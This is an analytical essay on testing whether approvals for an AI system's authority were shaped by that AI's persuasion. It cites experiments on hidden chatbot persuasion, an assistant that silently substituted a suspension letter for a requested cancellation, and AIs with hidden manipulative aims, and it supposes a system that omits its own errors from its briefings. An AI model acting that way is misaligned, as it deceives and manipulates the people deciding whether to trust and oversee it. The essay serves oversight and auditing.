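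The hidden persuasion did not detectably change trust in AI. At the end, the stealth group trusted the chatbot 0.026 standard deviations more than the other participants did and viewed AI in general 0.052 standard deviations more favourably, but neither difference was statistically significant. Some people do seem to have noticed the persuasion, since the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

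Trust had risen earlier, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, during the four weeks of ordinary use. It is unclear how much of that rise came from using the chatbot, because there was no comparison group at that stage and the researchers were paying participants to complete tasks with the chatbot. Each week's average also covered only those who replied, so it may have risen because dissatisfied users dropped out.

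### What the small effect implies for approvals of AI

The experiment is good evidence that a company could not win a referendum on AI authority by secretly instructing a popular chatbot to slip remarks into its conversations. Most residents would seldom raise a subject that gave the chatbot a chance to make them. The tactic might still work in a very close referendum, where a one-point shift could decide the result.

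Every one of the city's briefings is about hospital payments, so they do not depend on an opening and are closer to the single open conversation. Without the briefings, the motion would have won 61 votes if they had shifted the vote by one point, and 41 if they had shifted it by 21 points, below the 51 it needed. The 21-point figure is not a forecast, because a briefing cannot reply to its reader as a chatbot can, and the researchers measured the effect immediately after the conversation. In an earlier trial on the same platform, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine.

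The chatbot argued about basic income and never about its own powers, so the results on trust cannot show how well an AI would argue for itself. An AI might also gain support without arguing, just by being useful every day, and this may have caused the rise in trust during the first four weeks. That rise happened before the researchers divided people into groups, so their later comparison of the groups could not measure it.

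The experiment also shows how a tracking test can miss influence. The hidden arguments had a small effect at the end even though it did not grow with exposure, so a lack of growth does not prove that the AI had no influence. Timing may matter too, since the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure, among people who had a conversation with an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey. These people chose their own conversations, so something other than timing may explain the difference. Still, the city would do well to ask members for their views soon after some briefings and again some weeks later.

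### Views that move because the AI performs well

A member who changes their view to yes because payment times have fallen is responding to evidence rather than pressure. The records would still show the pattern the test looks for, which is a view that moved towards the system's position as the member gained experience of the system. Subtracting the panel's change removes this kind of movement only if the panel also learned that payment times had fallen.

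A very short conversation with an AI can change how people see it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people spent five minutes talking to an AI about an emotional experience. They found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, and 70.1% then chose an AI for sharing emotions in future. They seem to have learned from experience, although five minutes is not long to judge whom to confide in.

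Experience is a good guide to an AI's quality only if people can tell when it was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with students and reasoning questions. In one of their experiments, an AI discussed four questions with each student and was either right every time or wrong every time. On a fifth question, which the student had answered correctly and confidently, it argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students whom it persuaded:

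| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no statistically significant difference. In a similar experiment without feedback, reliance on the AI did not change from one conversation to the next. Students generally trusted the AI from the start and lost trust only when they saw it make mistakes. So if the members never see independently checked results, their growing support is not evidence that the system is performing well. A good record is risky even with feedback, because it made students much more willing to accept a false answer on the fifth question.

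The city can partly separate the effect of the system's performance from the effect of its persuasion by having the auditor publish the payment times a few weeks before the first briefing and asking members for their views in between. If approval has already risen from 45 to 53 by then, the motion has enough support before the system argues for it.

Another approach is to compare the direction in which views moved with the result of a fair discussion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) does this using deliberative polls, in which a representative group of people state their views before and after studying balanced material, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts who disagree. The researchers took 65 proposals from past polls, many about how AI chatbots should behave, and recruited 4,088 Americans to each talk to one of six AI models. Most discussed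 some of the proposals, while a control group talked about travel.

About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On the questions about chatbots, individuals moved by an average of 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Average views tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, and Hewitt and colleagues found no such tendency in the control group. They consider this a sign of desirable influence, but warn that people can move in the same direction for different reasons. The polls also brought people's opinions closer together, but the AI conversations did not. If the members moved towards yes and a deliberative poll without AI moved towards no, that would be a reason to examine the briefings closely, though the briefings might contain a good argument that the poll had missed.

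### What members remember and how they explain themselves

If a city recorded nothing beforehand, asking members afterwards what they used to think could produce badly wrong answers. In *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, people working from home tried to recall how they had earlier rated their productivity and stress. When their ratings had changed, the recalled rating was usually closer to the current one than to the original. If 12 of the 24 members who moved to yes believed that they had always approved, approval before the briefings would appear to have been 57 instead of 45. The rise of 17 would shrink to five, and subtracting the panel's three points would leave two.

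The city can't correct for this with a standard adjustment, because people don't always misremember their past views as closer to their current ones. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* compared what American voters expected before an election with what they later remembered expecting. Harris voters remembered being more optimistic about their candidate's chances than they had reported, and Trump voters remembered being more pessimistic. The researchers suggest that these errors may have helped people make sense of how they felt after the result.

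People can also be wrong about what moved them. *Stranger than Fiction* describes a classic study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson, who asked shoppers to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but gave reasons other than its position. In later experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly swapped people's answers. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports that people often fail to notice the swap, and may then defend a choice they never made.

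A member who says the ledger persuaded them may therefore have responded to flattery, and one who says the briefings made no difference may be mistaken. How good an AI seems is also a poor guide to its influence. Participants in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment rated some of the six models as much more accurate and compelling than others, yet the models changed participants' views to a similar extent.

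Other findings are less discouraging. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people remembered their earlier ratings exactly in about 46% of trials, but when the researchers had altered a rating, people adopted the false one only 2.7% of the time. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people described how they had made choices, such as which home to rent, more accurately than observers could. The observers were also quite accurate, so some of people's accuracy about their own choices may not come from looking inward.

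According to *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, Nisbett and Wilson thought people are often wrong about why they think something but know much better what they think. The tracking test should therefore rely on members' answers, given at the time, about whether they approve. The reasons members give are still worth collecting as leads to check against the log.

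### When acts and opinions come apart

An approval is an act, and an AI can change what people do without much changing what they think. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain. AI models tried to persuade some of them to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. These people were more likely to sign than those who had a neutral conversation, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the second, their support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

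The researchers used several models and ways of persuading, which let them check whether the versions that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. They found no sign of this. The correlation between opinion change and signing was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, though with so few versions they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Giving people information about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signing rose mainly among those who already did.

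An AI could change the result of a vote by changing who turns out. Suppose the city holds a referendum among 1,000 residents, of whom 450 favour the motion and 550 oppose it. If 40% of each side votes, the motion loses by 180 votes to 220. If the AI persuades more supporters to vote, raising their turnout to 60%, the motion wins by 270 to 220. A test that tracked only opinions would find no influence, because nobody's opinion changed. The city therefore also has to record what people do, including who votes and who campaigns.

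People may also approve something they did not ask for. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, gave 360 people a simulated investment to manage with a scripted AI assistant. After a major investor pulled out, all of them decided to withdraw and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Of these 60, 45 sent the letter, and 11 of those 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Participants rated this assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than one that simply obeyed.

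The other 34 said that they now preferred suspension. Yang asked them only after they had sent the letter, so they may have noticed the change and agreed with it, or adjusted their view to fit what they had done. Even without a substitution, when the assistant wrote the letter that people had asked for, 26 of 60 went back to preferring suspension. Since 53 of those 60 had sent the cancellation letter, at least 19 people sent it and then said they preferred suspension. Some of the mismatch in the substitution group may therefore reflect an unreliable measure of intent or ordinary second thoughts.

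The risk to the assembly is greatest when the system drafts the motion, because members who want a cap on automated payments could skim a draft that leaves it out and vote yes. To catch this, members can write down which powers they mean to grant before they see the draft, and a clerk can compare their answers with the draft before the vote.

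## Taking the AI's arguments out of the case

Members' recorded answers can show that they moved towards yes, but not which of the AI system's arguments moved them. A removal test takes those arguments out of the case for the motion and checks whether the approval survives. The city can run it in three ways:

- **Setting aside.** The city asks the assembly members how they would vote if they disregarded the system's arguments.
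- **Fresh panel.** The city recruits new people and gives them the record of the debate, including the officials' testimony and the results of the trial period, with the system's arguments deleted.
- **Independent check.** People who do not rely on the system rebuild each argument from the original accounts, or at least check it, and the city removes only the arguments that fail.

Asking members to set aside the AI's arguments takes little time or money, but it measures only what they believe they would do without them. A fresh panel shows how much the arguments add to approval among people like the members. An independent check establishes whether the arguments are sound, but it doesn't measure their influence on anyone.

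The fresh panel resembles the panel in a comparison test, but the city can recruit several panels and assign each a version of the record by lot. It then compares the panels with each other instead of with the assembly, so the comparison is fair even if someone challenges the vote months later. However, the panels respond to arguments on paper, while the assembly members heard them over six months.

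### Two arguments and four panels

Suppose the system gave the assembly two arguments for automated hospital payments. The cost argument was that the city would save the staff time it now spends on signatures. The error argument was that fewer payments went to the wrong place during the trial than in the year before. The city gives each possible version of the record to a large panel:

| The system's arguments in the record | Yes votes per 100 people |
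|---|---|
| Cost and error | 62 |
| Error only | 60 |
| Cost only | 59 |
| Neither | 48 |

With both the cost argument and the error argument removed, the motion gets 48 votes and fails, because it needs 51. Removing only the cost argument loses two votes, and removing only the error argument loses three, so the motion passes in both cases. An investigator who removes the arguments only one at a time may therefore wrongly conclude that the approval did not depend on what the system argued.

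The mistake arises because some votes are overdetermined. Compared with a record that contains neither argument, the error argument alone wins 12 votes and the cost argument alone wins 11, but together they win only 14. If neither argument puts anyone off, at least 12 + 11 − 14 = 9 people must have found either argument sufficient. When the investigator removes one argument, the other still persuades those people. Removing only the error argument loses three votes and removing only the cost argument loses two, so the separate removals account for just five of the 14.

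The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide the 14 votes between the arguments by averaging the votes each one adds over every possible order. The cost argument adds 11 votes if it comes first and two if it comes second, an average of 6.5. The error argument adds 12 if it comes first and three if it comes second, an average of 7.5. The city can use these shares to decide which argument to check first, but not to determine whether the motion would have passed.

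Arguments can also depend on each other. Suppose the system told members about a fault in its software and then argued that an update had fixed it. Members might approve if they heard about both the fault and the update, or about neither, but refuse if they heard only about the fault. An investigator who removed only the argument about the update would then conclude that the approval depended on the system, even though the system had also raised the worry.

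The city would have to test every combination of arguments to be sure of catching every such pattern. With *n* arguments there are 2ⁿ versions of the record, so five arguments would require 32 panels, and ten would require an impractical 1,024. The city can instead start with the version that contains none of the system's arguments, to see whether the approval depends on them as a whole. It can then remove arguments in groups, keeping together those that make the same point in different words.

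Detecting small effects also requires large panels. The city would need about 4,800 people in each panel for a drop of two points to be statistically significant. A small test of a single argument will therefore usually find no significant effect, whether or not another argument could take its place.

### Why setting an argument aside rarely works

People often keep a belief after they learn that the evidence for it was worthless. The classic demonstration is *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975). The researchers asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, gave them scores unrelated to their answers, and then told them the scores were fake. Students who had received high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than students who had received low scores did.

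One explanation is that people find their own reasons to believe what they have been told, and they keep those reasons after the original claim is set aside. A student with a high score might decide that they have always been good at reading people. Similarly, a member who hears the system's error argument may remember an official who once paid the wrong hospital. If the city later asks the member to set that argument aside, they will still have the memory, and it will seem unrelated to the AI.

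Psychologists have found a similar pattern with corrected news, called the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. People who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, though less so if the correction offered another cause. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies of this effect and found that corrections did not entirely remove the influence of misinformation. The remaining influence was small on average, but it could still matter to a motion that fails by three votes.

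In those experiments, people learned that the information was false. A member trying to set aside the cost argument may still believe it, which makes the task harder. A juror told to disregard inadmissible evidence is in a more similar position, since the evidence may well be true. Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies of such instructions and found that the evidence still affected verdicts.

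A member may also say they would have voted yes anyway because few people like to admit that a machine talked them into something. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One’s Own (Epistemic) Case*, observes that people often have to judge their own thinking, even though legal proceedings forbid anyone to judge their own case. The city can avoid this problem by asking a panel that has never heard the AI's arguments.

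Asking members to set the system's arguments aside is still useful, because the main errors probably favor continued approval. Members may still be influenced by what they heard, or embarrassed to change their minds. If 60 members say they would still approve, the city has learned very little. If only 45 do, that is fairly strong evidence that the approval depended on the system's arguments. However, some members may overcorrect to show their independence, so a fall of one or two votes would not mean much.

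### Influence that is not an argument

All three methods start from a list of the system's arguments, but the list leaves out some of the system's influence. One example is framing, the choice of how to describe the same facts. A briefing could report that 99.2% of payments arrive correctly or that eight in every thousand go astray. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a deadly disease. When the descriptions counted the lives each programme would save, 72% chose the one with a guaranteed result. When they counted the deaths instead, 22% did, although the numbers were equivalent. An editor who deletes the system's arguments from a briefing may leave its framing in place, so the panel would still see it.

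Deleting the AI's arguments also cannot add an option that was missing from the record. A panel that reads the system's uncapped motion without its arguments faces the same choice as the committee member who would have preferred a cap. An independent checker asked to test two arguments might approve both and never ask about a cap.

The AI's arguments can also reach the panel through people who repeat them. Suppose the mayor reads the error argument in a briefing and uses it in a speech. If the clerk deletes the system's briefings but keeps the speech because a human gave it, the argument is still in the case. The panel might then return 60 votes instead of 48, and the city would conclude that the approval did not depend on the AI's influence. The clerk therefore has to delete the argument wherever it appears, including in testimony by people who never opened a briefing.

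Taking out the AI's arguments can also remove some that the mayor would have reached alone. If the mayor would have noticed the fall in errors without help, that argument belongs in the baseline. Speeches from before the first briefing can settle some of these cases. For the rest, the city can give the accounts to someone who has seen neither the briefings nor the speech and check whether that person reaches the same point.

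### Whether a belief's origin counts against it

So far, the test has removed arguments because of their source. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief's source counts against it at all.

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts a simple case in which learning what caused a belief undermines it. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you are no longer justified in holding it, because the pill would have had the same effect whether or not it was true.

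A briefing, unlike a pill, can contain reasons. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. A member who says "I voted yes because the briefing sent me to the ledger, and I read it" is in the same position. The difficult cases are those in which the cause of a belief has no bearing on whether it is true.

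Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses a famous case. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a distinction between kinds of truth that those from Harvard tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound. Vavova reports White's view that any force this worry has comes from other sources, such as disagreement. On that view, Cohen should be troubled that intelligent people who know the arguments reject his conclusion.

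Vavova's best reply is that the worry can remain even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, the absence of dissent would not be reassuring. An assembly's unanimous vote would not be reassuring either if every member had read the same slanted briefing beforehand.

Vavova's own proposal begins with an imagined experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly people, and become convinced that they do. A researcher then emails you to say that the video subliminally primed half of the participants to read the data that way, but will not tell you which half you were in. You cannot dismiss this by replying that the data were compelling, because the priming would make them seem so. The researcher might also have been primed at some time, but has no evidence of it. Vavova concludes that people must revise a belief to the extent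 that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason cannot rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it.

Assembly members who learn only that an AI wrote their briefings know that the briefings might be slanted, as any briefing might. If they also learn that half of the briefings left out misdirected payments, they have reason to think they are probably mistaken and should revise their views. Vavova rejects the stricter rule that people must revise unless they can show independently that they are not mistaken, because it leads to scepticism about nearly everything.

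Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the disputed distinction. To assess himself independently, he would have to set aside everything he believes, so the rule requires nothing of him. Vavova regards this as correct, since nobody can weigh evidence without taking something for granted. But it is a weakness when the rule is applied to an assembly that learned all it knows about hospital payments from one system, because that assembly is uncomfortably close to the imagined Cohen's position. The more the members have learned from the system, the less they know that could give them an independent reason for doubt. They can only get such a reason from outside, for example from an auditor.

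### Discounting an argument instead of deleting it

The rule against using a belief to support itself has a standard form in the debate about disagreement, which Christensen calls Independence. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, he argues that you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own view when judging how seriously to take someone who disagrees with you. Suppose two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first cannot argue that the other must have made a mistake because the share is $43.

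The idea is hard to state exactly. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* works towards a definition with the case of Alicia, who draws a conclusion from two facts about people's birthdays and is 99% confident in it. She then learns that someone has slipped her a drug that makes people get 30% of such problems wrong without noticing. She should now treat herself as a measuring device with a known error rate and lower her confidence to about 70%. Even if her logic was perfect, she should not reason that the facts imply her conclusion, that she accepted it, and that the drug must therefore have spared her.

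Alicia has to set aside the direct support that the two facts give to her conclusion. She may still use other information about her reasoning, such as how hard the problem was or whether the drug affects this kind of name. Similarly, a member who doubts a briefing can ask who wrote it, how often its figures have been right and whether anybody checked them, but cannot use the briefing's own conclusion as evidence that it is reliable.

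Alicia's case also shows that independence is milder than removal. She ends at 70% rather than at what she would have believed had she never heard the two facts, because having reached the conclusion is still some evidence for it. A fresh panel that never sees the error argument gives no weight to the system having made it. Under independence, if similar claims by the system have held up 70% of the time, members would trust this one at about 70%. Removal is the right way to find out what an approval depends on, but it is too severe as a rule about what people should believe.

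The strongest objection to Independence comes from Lord's *From Independence to Conciliationism* (2013). In Lord's example, you have moved into a flat where post still arrives for Adams, a former tenant. Priscilla, who sorts the post, concludes that Adams still lives there. You know that only you and your roommate live there. Under Independence, you may not use that knowledge to judge how reliable Priscilla's belief is, which seems absurd. A defender could answer that you may dismiss her view because you have more evidence than she does. Lord finds it bizarre that you could mention having more evidence but not say what it is.

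This objection works against a rule that covers every disagreement. By the same reasoning, a member who has gone through the ledger can cite its contents to answer a critic who hasn't. But nothing in Lord's example suggests that your thinking about your own flat has gone wrong. Alicia has good evidence that her thinking may have gone wrong, and so does a member who learns that the briefings hid some of the errors. They have a much stronger reason to step back from their own reasoning.

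### Whether every outlook has a suspect history

An opponent could say that every belief has a cause, so it is arbitrary to worry about beliefs caused by an AI. In *Whistling a Thin Tune*, Srinivasan examines a general form of this worry, which she calls genealogical anxiety, the fear that a belief or value will lose its standing once people see the accidents of history that produced it.

Williams, the source of the critical theory principle, thought the worry applied to ethics but not to science. Einstein's physics explains why Newton's worked as well as it did, so a Newtonian has reasons of their own to regard the change as progress. A defender of the old French monarchy had no such reasons to accept liberal equality. Liberals won, but not necessarily by winning an argument, because the two sides did not agree on what the argument was about. Williams thought this should not trouble anyone,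 because people are shaped by the same history as their values and cannot choose those values from outside it.

Srinivasan objects that Williams tests science more leniently than ethics, and that science would also fail the stricter test. He compares Einstein with Newton, a close intellectual ancestor, rather than with people whose religious outlook gave them no reason to welcome modern science. She also notes that a believer in objective moral truth could reply to Williams that upbringing and persuasion sometimes enable people to see the truth. On this view, a member whom the AI persuaded has not necessarily been misled. Williams would presumably answer that the truth of the outlook does not help explain why people came to share it.

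Williams's own reply is still the best objection to the anxiety, but it does little to help the assembly. The members had views about human sign-off before the briefings began, so six months of an AI's advice did not form them as a culture forms the people who grow up in it. The reply would suit a generation that had taken such advice since childhood. A removal test could not return those people to an earlier outlook, because they would never have had one.

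Many uncertain cases fall between the pill and the ordinary history that every belief has. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls them grey cases. In these cases, learning where a belief came from makes the person uneasy but does not justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that it can still give the person a practical reason to investigate. Most approvals that followed an AI's briefings are likely to be grey cases, which favours checking the AI's arguments over deleting them.

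### A sound argument that only the AI found

The case for checking is strongest when the system has noticed something that nobody else had. Suppose it goes through 11 years of payments and finds that most of the misdirected ones were sent on the last working day of the month, when officials sign hundreds in a row. Members regarded the human signature as a safeguard, but it was failing when the city relied on it most. This argument wins 14 votes. The auditor checks the same accounts and finds exactly the pattern the system described.

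A fresh panel that does not hear the argument gives the motion 48 votes, so the approval fails the removal test. But the members who approved the motion had an excellent reason to do so, and the panel rejected it because the city had withheld that reason. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an operation because of a scan would refuse if the doctor hid the scan. A failed removal test shows that an approval needed the AI's arguments, but the approval may still be well founded.

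Someone who distrusts the system could object that a true argument may still mislead. The system may have found ten patterns in the accounts and reported only the one that helped its case. This is a fair objection, and deleting the argument does not answer it, because the other nine patterns would stay hidden. The remedy is to send someone to look for them. An independent check could run as follows:

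1. A clerk lists every argument that came from the system, including those that members and officials repeated.
2. One team receives the question and the original accounts, but not the arguments. It looks for considerations on both sides and for options that the motion leaves out.
3. Another team sees the arguments and tries to refute them. It works from the original accounts, not from the system's extracts, and does not ask an AI from the same maker for help.
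4. The clerk removes the arguments that fail, explains what was wrong with them, and adds whatever the first team found.
5. A fresh panel votes on the corrected record.

If the team that worked without the AI's arguments arrives at one of them anyway, the case no longer depends on the AI for that argument. The team's failure to reach an argument is not evidence against it, because people may lack the time to read 11 years of payments. Confirming a pattern is often much easier than finding it, so an argument that nobody could have rebuilt may still pass a check.

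If the cost argument holds up but the error argument turns out to ignore payments that the bank reversed on the same day, the city needs to put the corrected record to a new panel. The earlier panels gave 59 votes to a record with only the cost argument, but they had not seen the clerk's correction. People who learn from the correction that the system undercounted its own errors may trust it less than people who never heard the claim, and the vote could fall below 51.

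### Proofs have a checker and values do not

In mathematics, people can sometimes verify an AI's argument completely without rebuilding it. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

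The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the library's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, working on an inert copy so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

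*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the proof for human readers. The 265-page draft of November 22 still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. Mathematicians could therefore be sure the theorem was true before anyone had finished explaining why in ordinary mathematical prose.

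Their confidence fails the removal test completely, because without the proof that Claude helped to find, the hypothesis would go back to being an open conjecture. That is no reason to doubt the hypothesis, since the checkers' results don't depend on where a proof came from. The city's auditors can copy some of the method by working outside the system's reach, using several checkers that do not share a design, and confirming that an argument proves what the motion needs.

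That last step takes human judgement even in mathematics, since people had to decide that the formal statement matches what they mean by the Riemann hypothesis. For a claim about values, that judgement is most of the problem. If the claim is that faster payments are worth the loss of a human signature, the auditor can establish how much faster the payments are, how many go astray and what the signatures cost. But the accounts don't determine how much it should matter that a person answers for each payment. Asking a second AI would only add another opinion, possibly with the same slant. A panel's agreement would show that other people share the judgement, but not that it is right.

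Williams's contrast between Newton and the French monarchy suggests a partial substitute. The city can ask whether a member's earlier outlook already contained reasons to regard the change as an improvement. Before the first briefing, members could write down what, if anything, would persuade them to give up the signature, such as "half as many errors, confirmed by the auditor". If a member's condition is met and the member votes yes, the change of view follows from a standard they held before hearing from the system.

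Another member might write that nothing would be enough, and still vote yes six months later. This member could be like Diana or like Bob. The auditor cannot tell which, so the assembly has to rely on its members' own judgement, which the briefings may have changed.

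## Telling approvers how their view was formed

No auditor can tell whether the member who gave up the human signature is more like Diana or more like Bob, but the city can ask the member. In a disclosure test, approvers learn the history of their approval and then vote again on whether they still stand by it. The comparison, tracking and removal tests instead estimate how people would have voted in circumstances that never arose.

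### Williams's question

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams turns the critical theory principle into a test people can apply to themselves. The test is whether a group would give up a belief if its members properly understood how they came to hold it.

Williams applies it to people whose instructors taught them that their social system is just. They look for an independent way to judge the instructors and find none. They also notice that the instructors, who benefit from the system, would believe in their own authority even if the system were unjust. That leaves them with no reason to accept the teaching, but they still have not discovered what a just system would be. Similarly, an assembly member who withdraws a yes vote has not shown that human signatures are better than automated payments.

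Ordinary schooling passes the test, although pupils often have to attend. Teachers have no obvious motive for teaching false arithmetic, and their lessons suggest other ways to check it. A member reading a briefing can similarly ask whether the AI system would have made a claim even if the claim were false, and whether anyone could find out without relying on the system.

### The weight of "sole"

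A belief fails Williams's test when the only reason a person holds it is another party's power and that party benefits from the belief. If power needed to be only part of the reason, almost everything people learn from each other would fail, since Williams counts even rational persuasion as a kind of power.

The word can also make it too easy for people to dismiss the system's influence. Suppose a member relied on the briefings but also dislikes paperwork. The system's influence is then not the sole reason for the yes vote, even though a dislike of paperwork would never have produced that vote on its own. It is more useful to ask whether the member's other reasons would be enough without the system's influence.

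If a member opened the ledger only because a briefing mentioned it, the ledger still gives them a reason to believe the claim apart from the briefing. "Sole reason" should therefore mean the only thing that supports the belief, not the only thing that led the person to it.

### Whether a view is one's own

In the philosopher John Christman's account of autonomy, or self-government, a value or desire is a person's own if they would not disown it after reflecting on how they acquired it. The reflection has to be reasonably clear-headed and free of influences that distort it.

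The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2003) explains that requiring people to approve of their attitudes is too strict a test of autonomy, because everyone has traits they dislike that are plainly theirs. Requiring them only to acknowledge an attitude is too weak, because an addict can acknowledge a craving. The entry also notes that someone can be autonomous in general but not in one respect, like a smoker who cannot quit. An independent-minded politician could likewise hold one view that came from the briefings and that they would give up after looking honestly at them.

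Williams asks whether a belief still has support, while Christman asks whether the person still recognises an attitude as theirs. Christman's question is useful when a member has decided that speed matters more than a signature, because that judgement can't be checked against a ledger.

### A second vote

The city could run a disclosure test like this:

1. An office independent of the system's maker gives each member a log of what the system told them, in briefings and in conversation.
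2. The auditor adds what the system left out, such as the three misdirected payments, and notes which of its claims held up.
3. Members learn how similar people voted without the briefings, which was 48 in favour out of 100. This comes last, because it puts pressure on members to conform as well as giving them evidence.
4. After some days for questions, the members vote again in secret.

The delay between the disclosure and the vote matters because a vote held an hour later might measure little except shock. Aytac points out that political decisions always face time limits and that group loyalties distort people's beliefs.

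The disclosure also mixes new facts with the history of the members' views. A member might vote no because three payments went astray, without caring who concealed them. To separate the two, the city can first hold a trial vote. It draws lots to give half the members the auditor's facts alone, and the other half the same facts along with the log, the omissions and the panel's result. Suppose each half contains 31 of the original 62 supporters:

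| What the members receive | Yes votes before | Yes votes after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 members: the facts alone | 31 | 27 |
| 50 members: the facts and the history | 31 | 18 |

The motion would still pass with 54 votes if everyone responded like the first group, but would fail with 36 if everyone responded like the second. The history reduces support by a further 18 percentage points. If one member in each half moved from no to yes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 34 points. Some of this drop is a reasonable response to evidence, since a system that hid three payments may have hidden other things.

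### What warnings and disclosures have done in experiments

No experiment has yet tried this on a vote to give an AI power, but researchers have tested parts of it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) briefly warned some people, before they talked to an AI, that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's view, or in a random direction if the person was near the middle.

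Without a warning, views moved about 8.4 points towards the AI's side on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this movement by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Averaging the reductions in points instead of percentages gave a reduction of 2.1 points. Telling people which side the AI was instructed to take made no significant further difference. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

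So a general warning helps, but much of the influence remains. If the briefings added 14 votes and a warning halved that, the motion would pass with 55, although it would have failed with 48 without the briefings. An approval given after a warning can therefore still be influence-dependent. Orchinik and Rand also found no significant variation in the warning's effect across topics and styles of argument, so there is no sign that it helped people tell good arguments from bad ones. They call for work on making people more discerning instead of just more sceptical.

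A more detailed disclosure had a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging people who asked about money towards risky decisions. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted the conversation after the AI's third reply with a warning that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, it labelled replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People could click to see the relevant wording, how it might influence them and which hidden aim it might serve.

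People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those who had it. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, so members' confidence at a second vote would be a poor guide to whether disclosure has worked.

Afterwards, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim, which is closer to what the city would do. Both groups then thought less of the advice, but people who had used DISARM still rated it lower than the others did on all five measures, including accuracy and whether they planned to act on it. Smith and colleagues did not ask people to rate the belief itself again after this, so we don't know from this experiment whether late disclosure undoes a change of mind. People often keep beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was worthless, which is a reason to expect only a partial reversal.

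The interface also had an advantage that a city would lack, because it took its labels from the AI's own plan for each reply. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. The city's log should therefore focus on what the system said and omitted, which people can check, and be cautious about naming tactics. Williams gives another reason for caution, arguing that nobody can separate acceptable from unacceptable persuasion by its methods without considering whether the beliefs it produces are true.

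### Why a label saying "AI" is not enough

Telling members only that an AI wrote their briefings could make a slanted briefing more credible. Stanford (2025) describes research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing messages when they were told that an AI had written them. They considered AI better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

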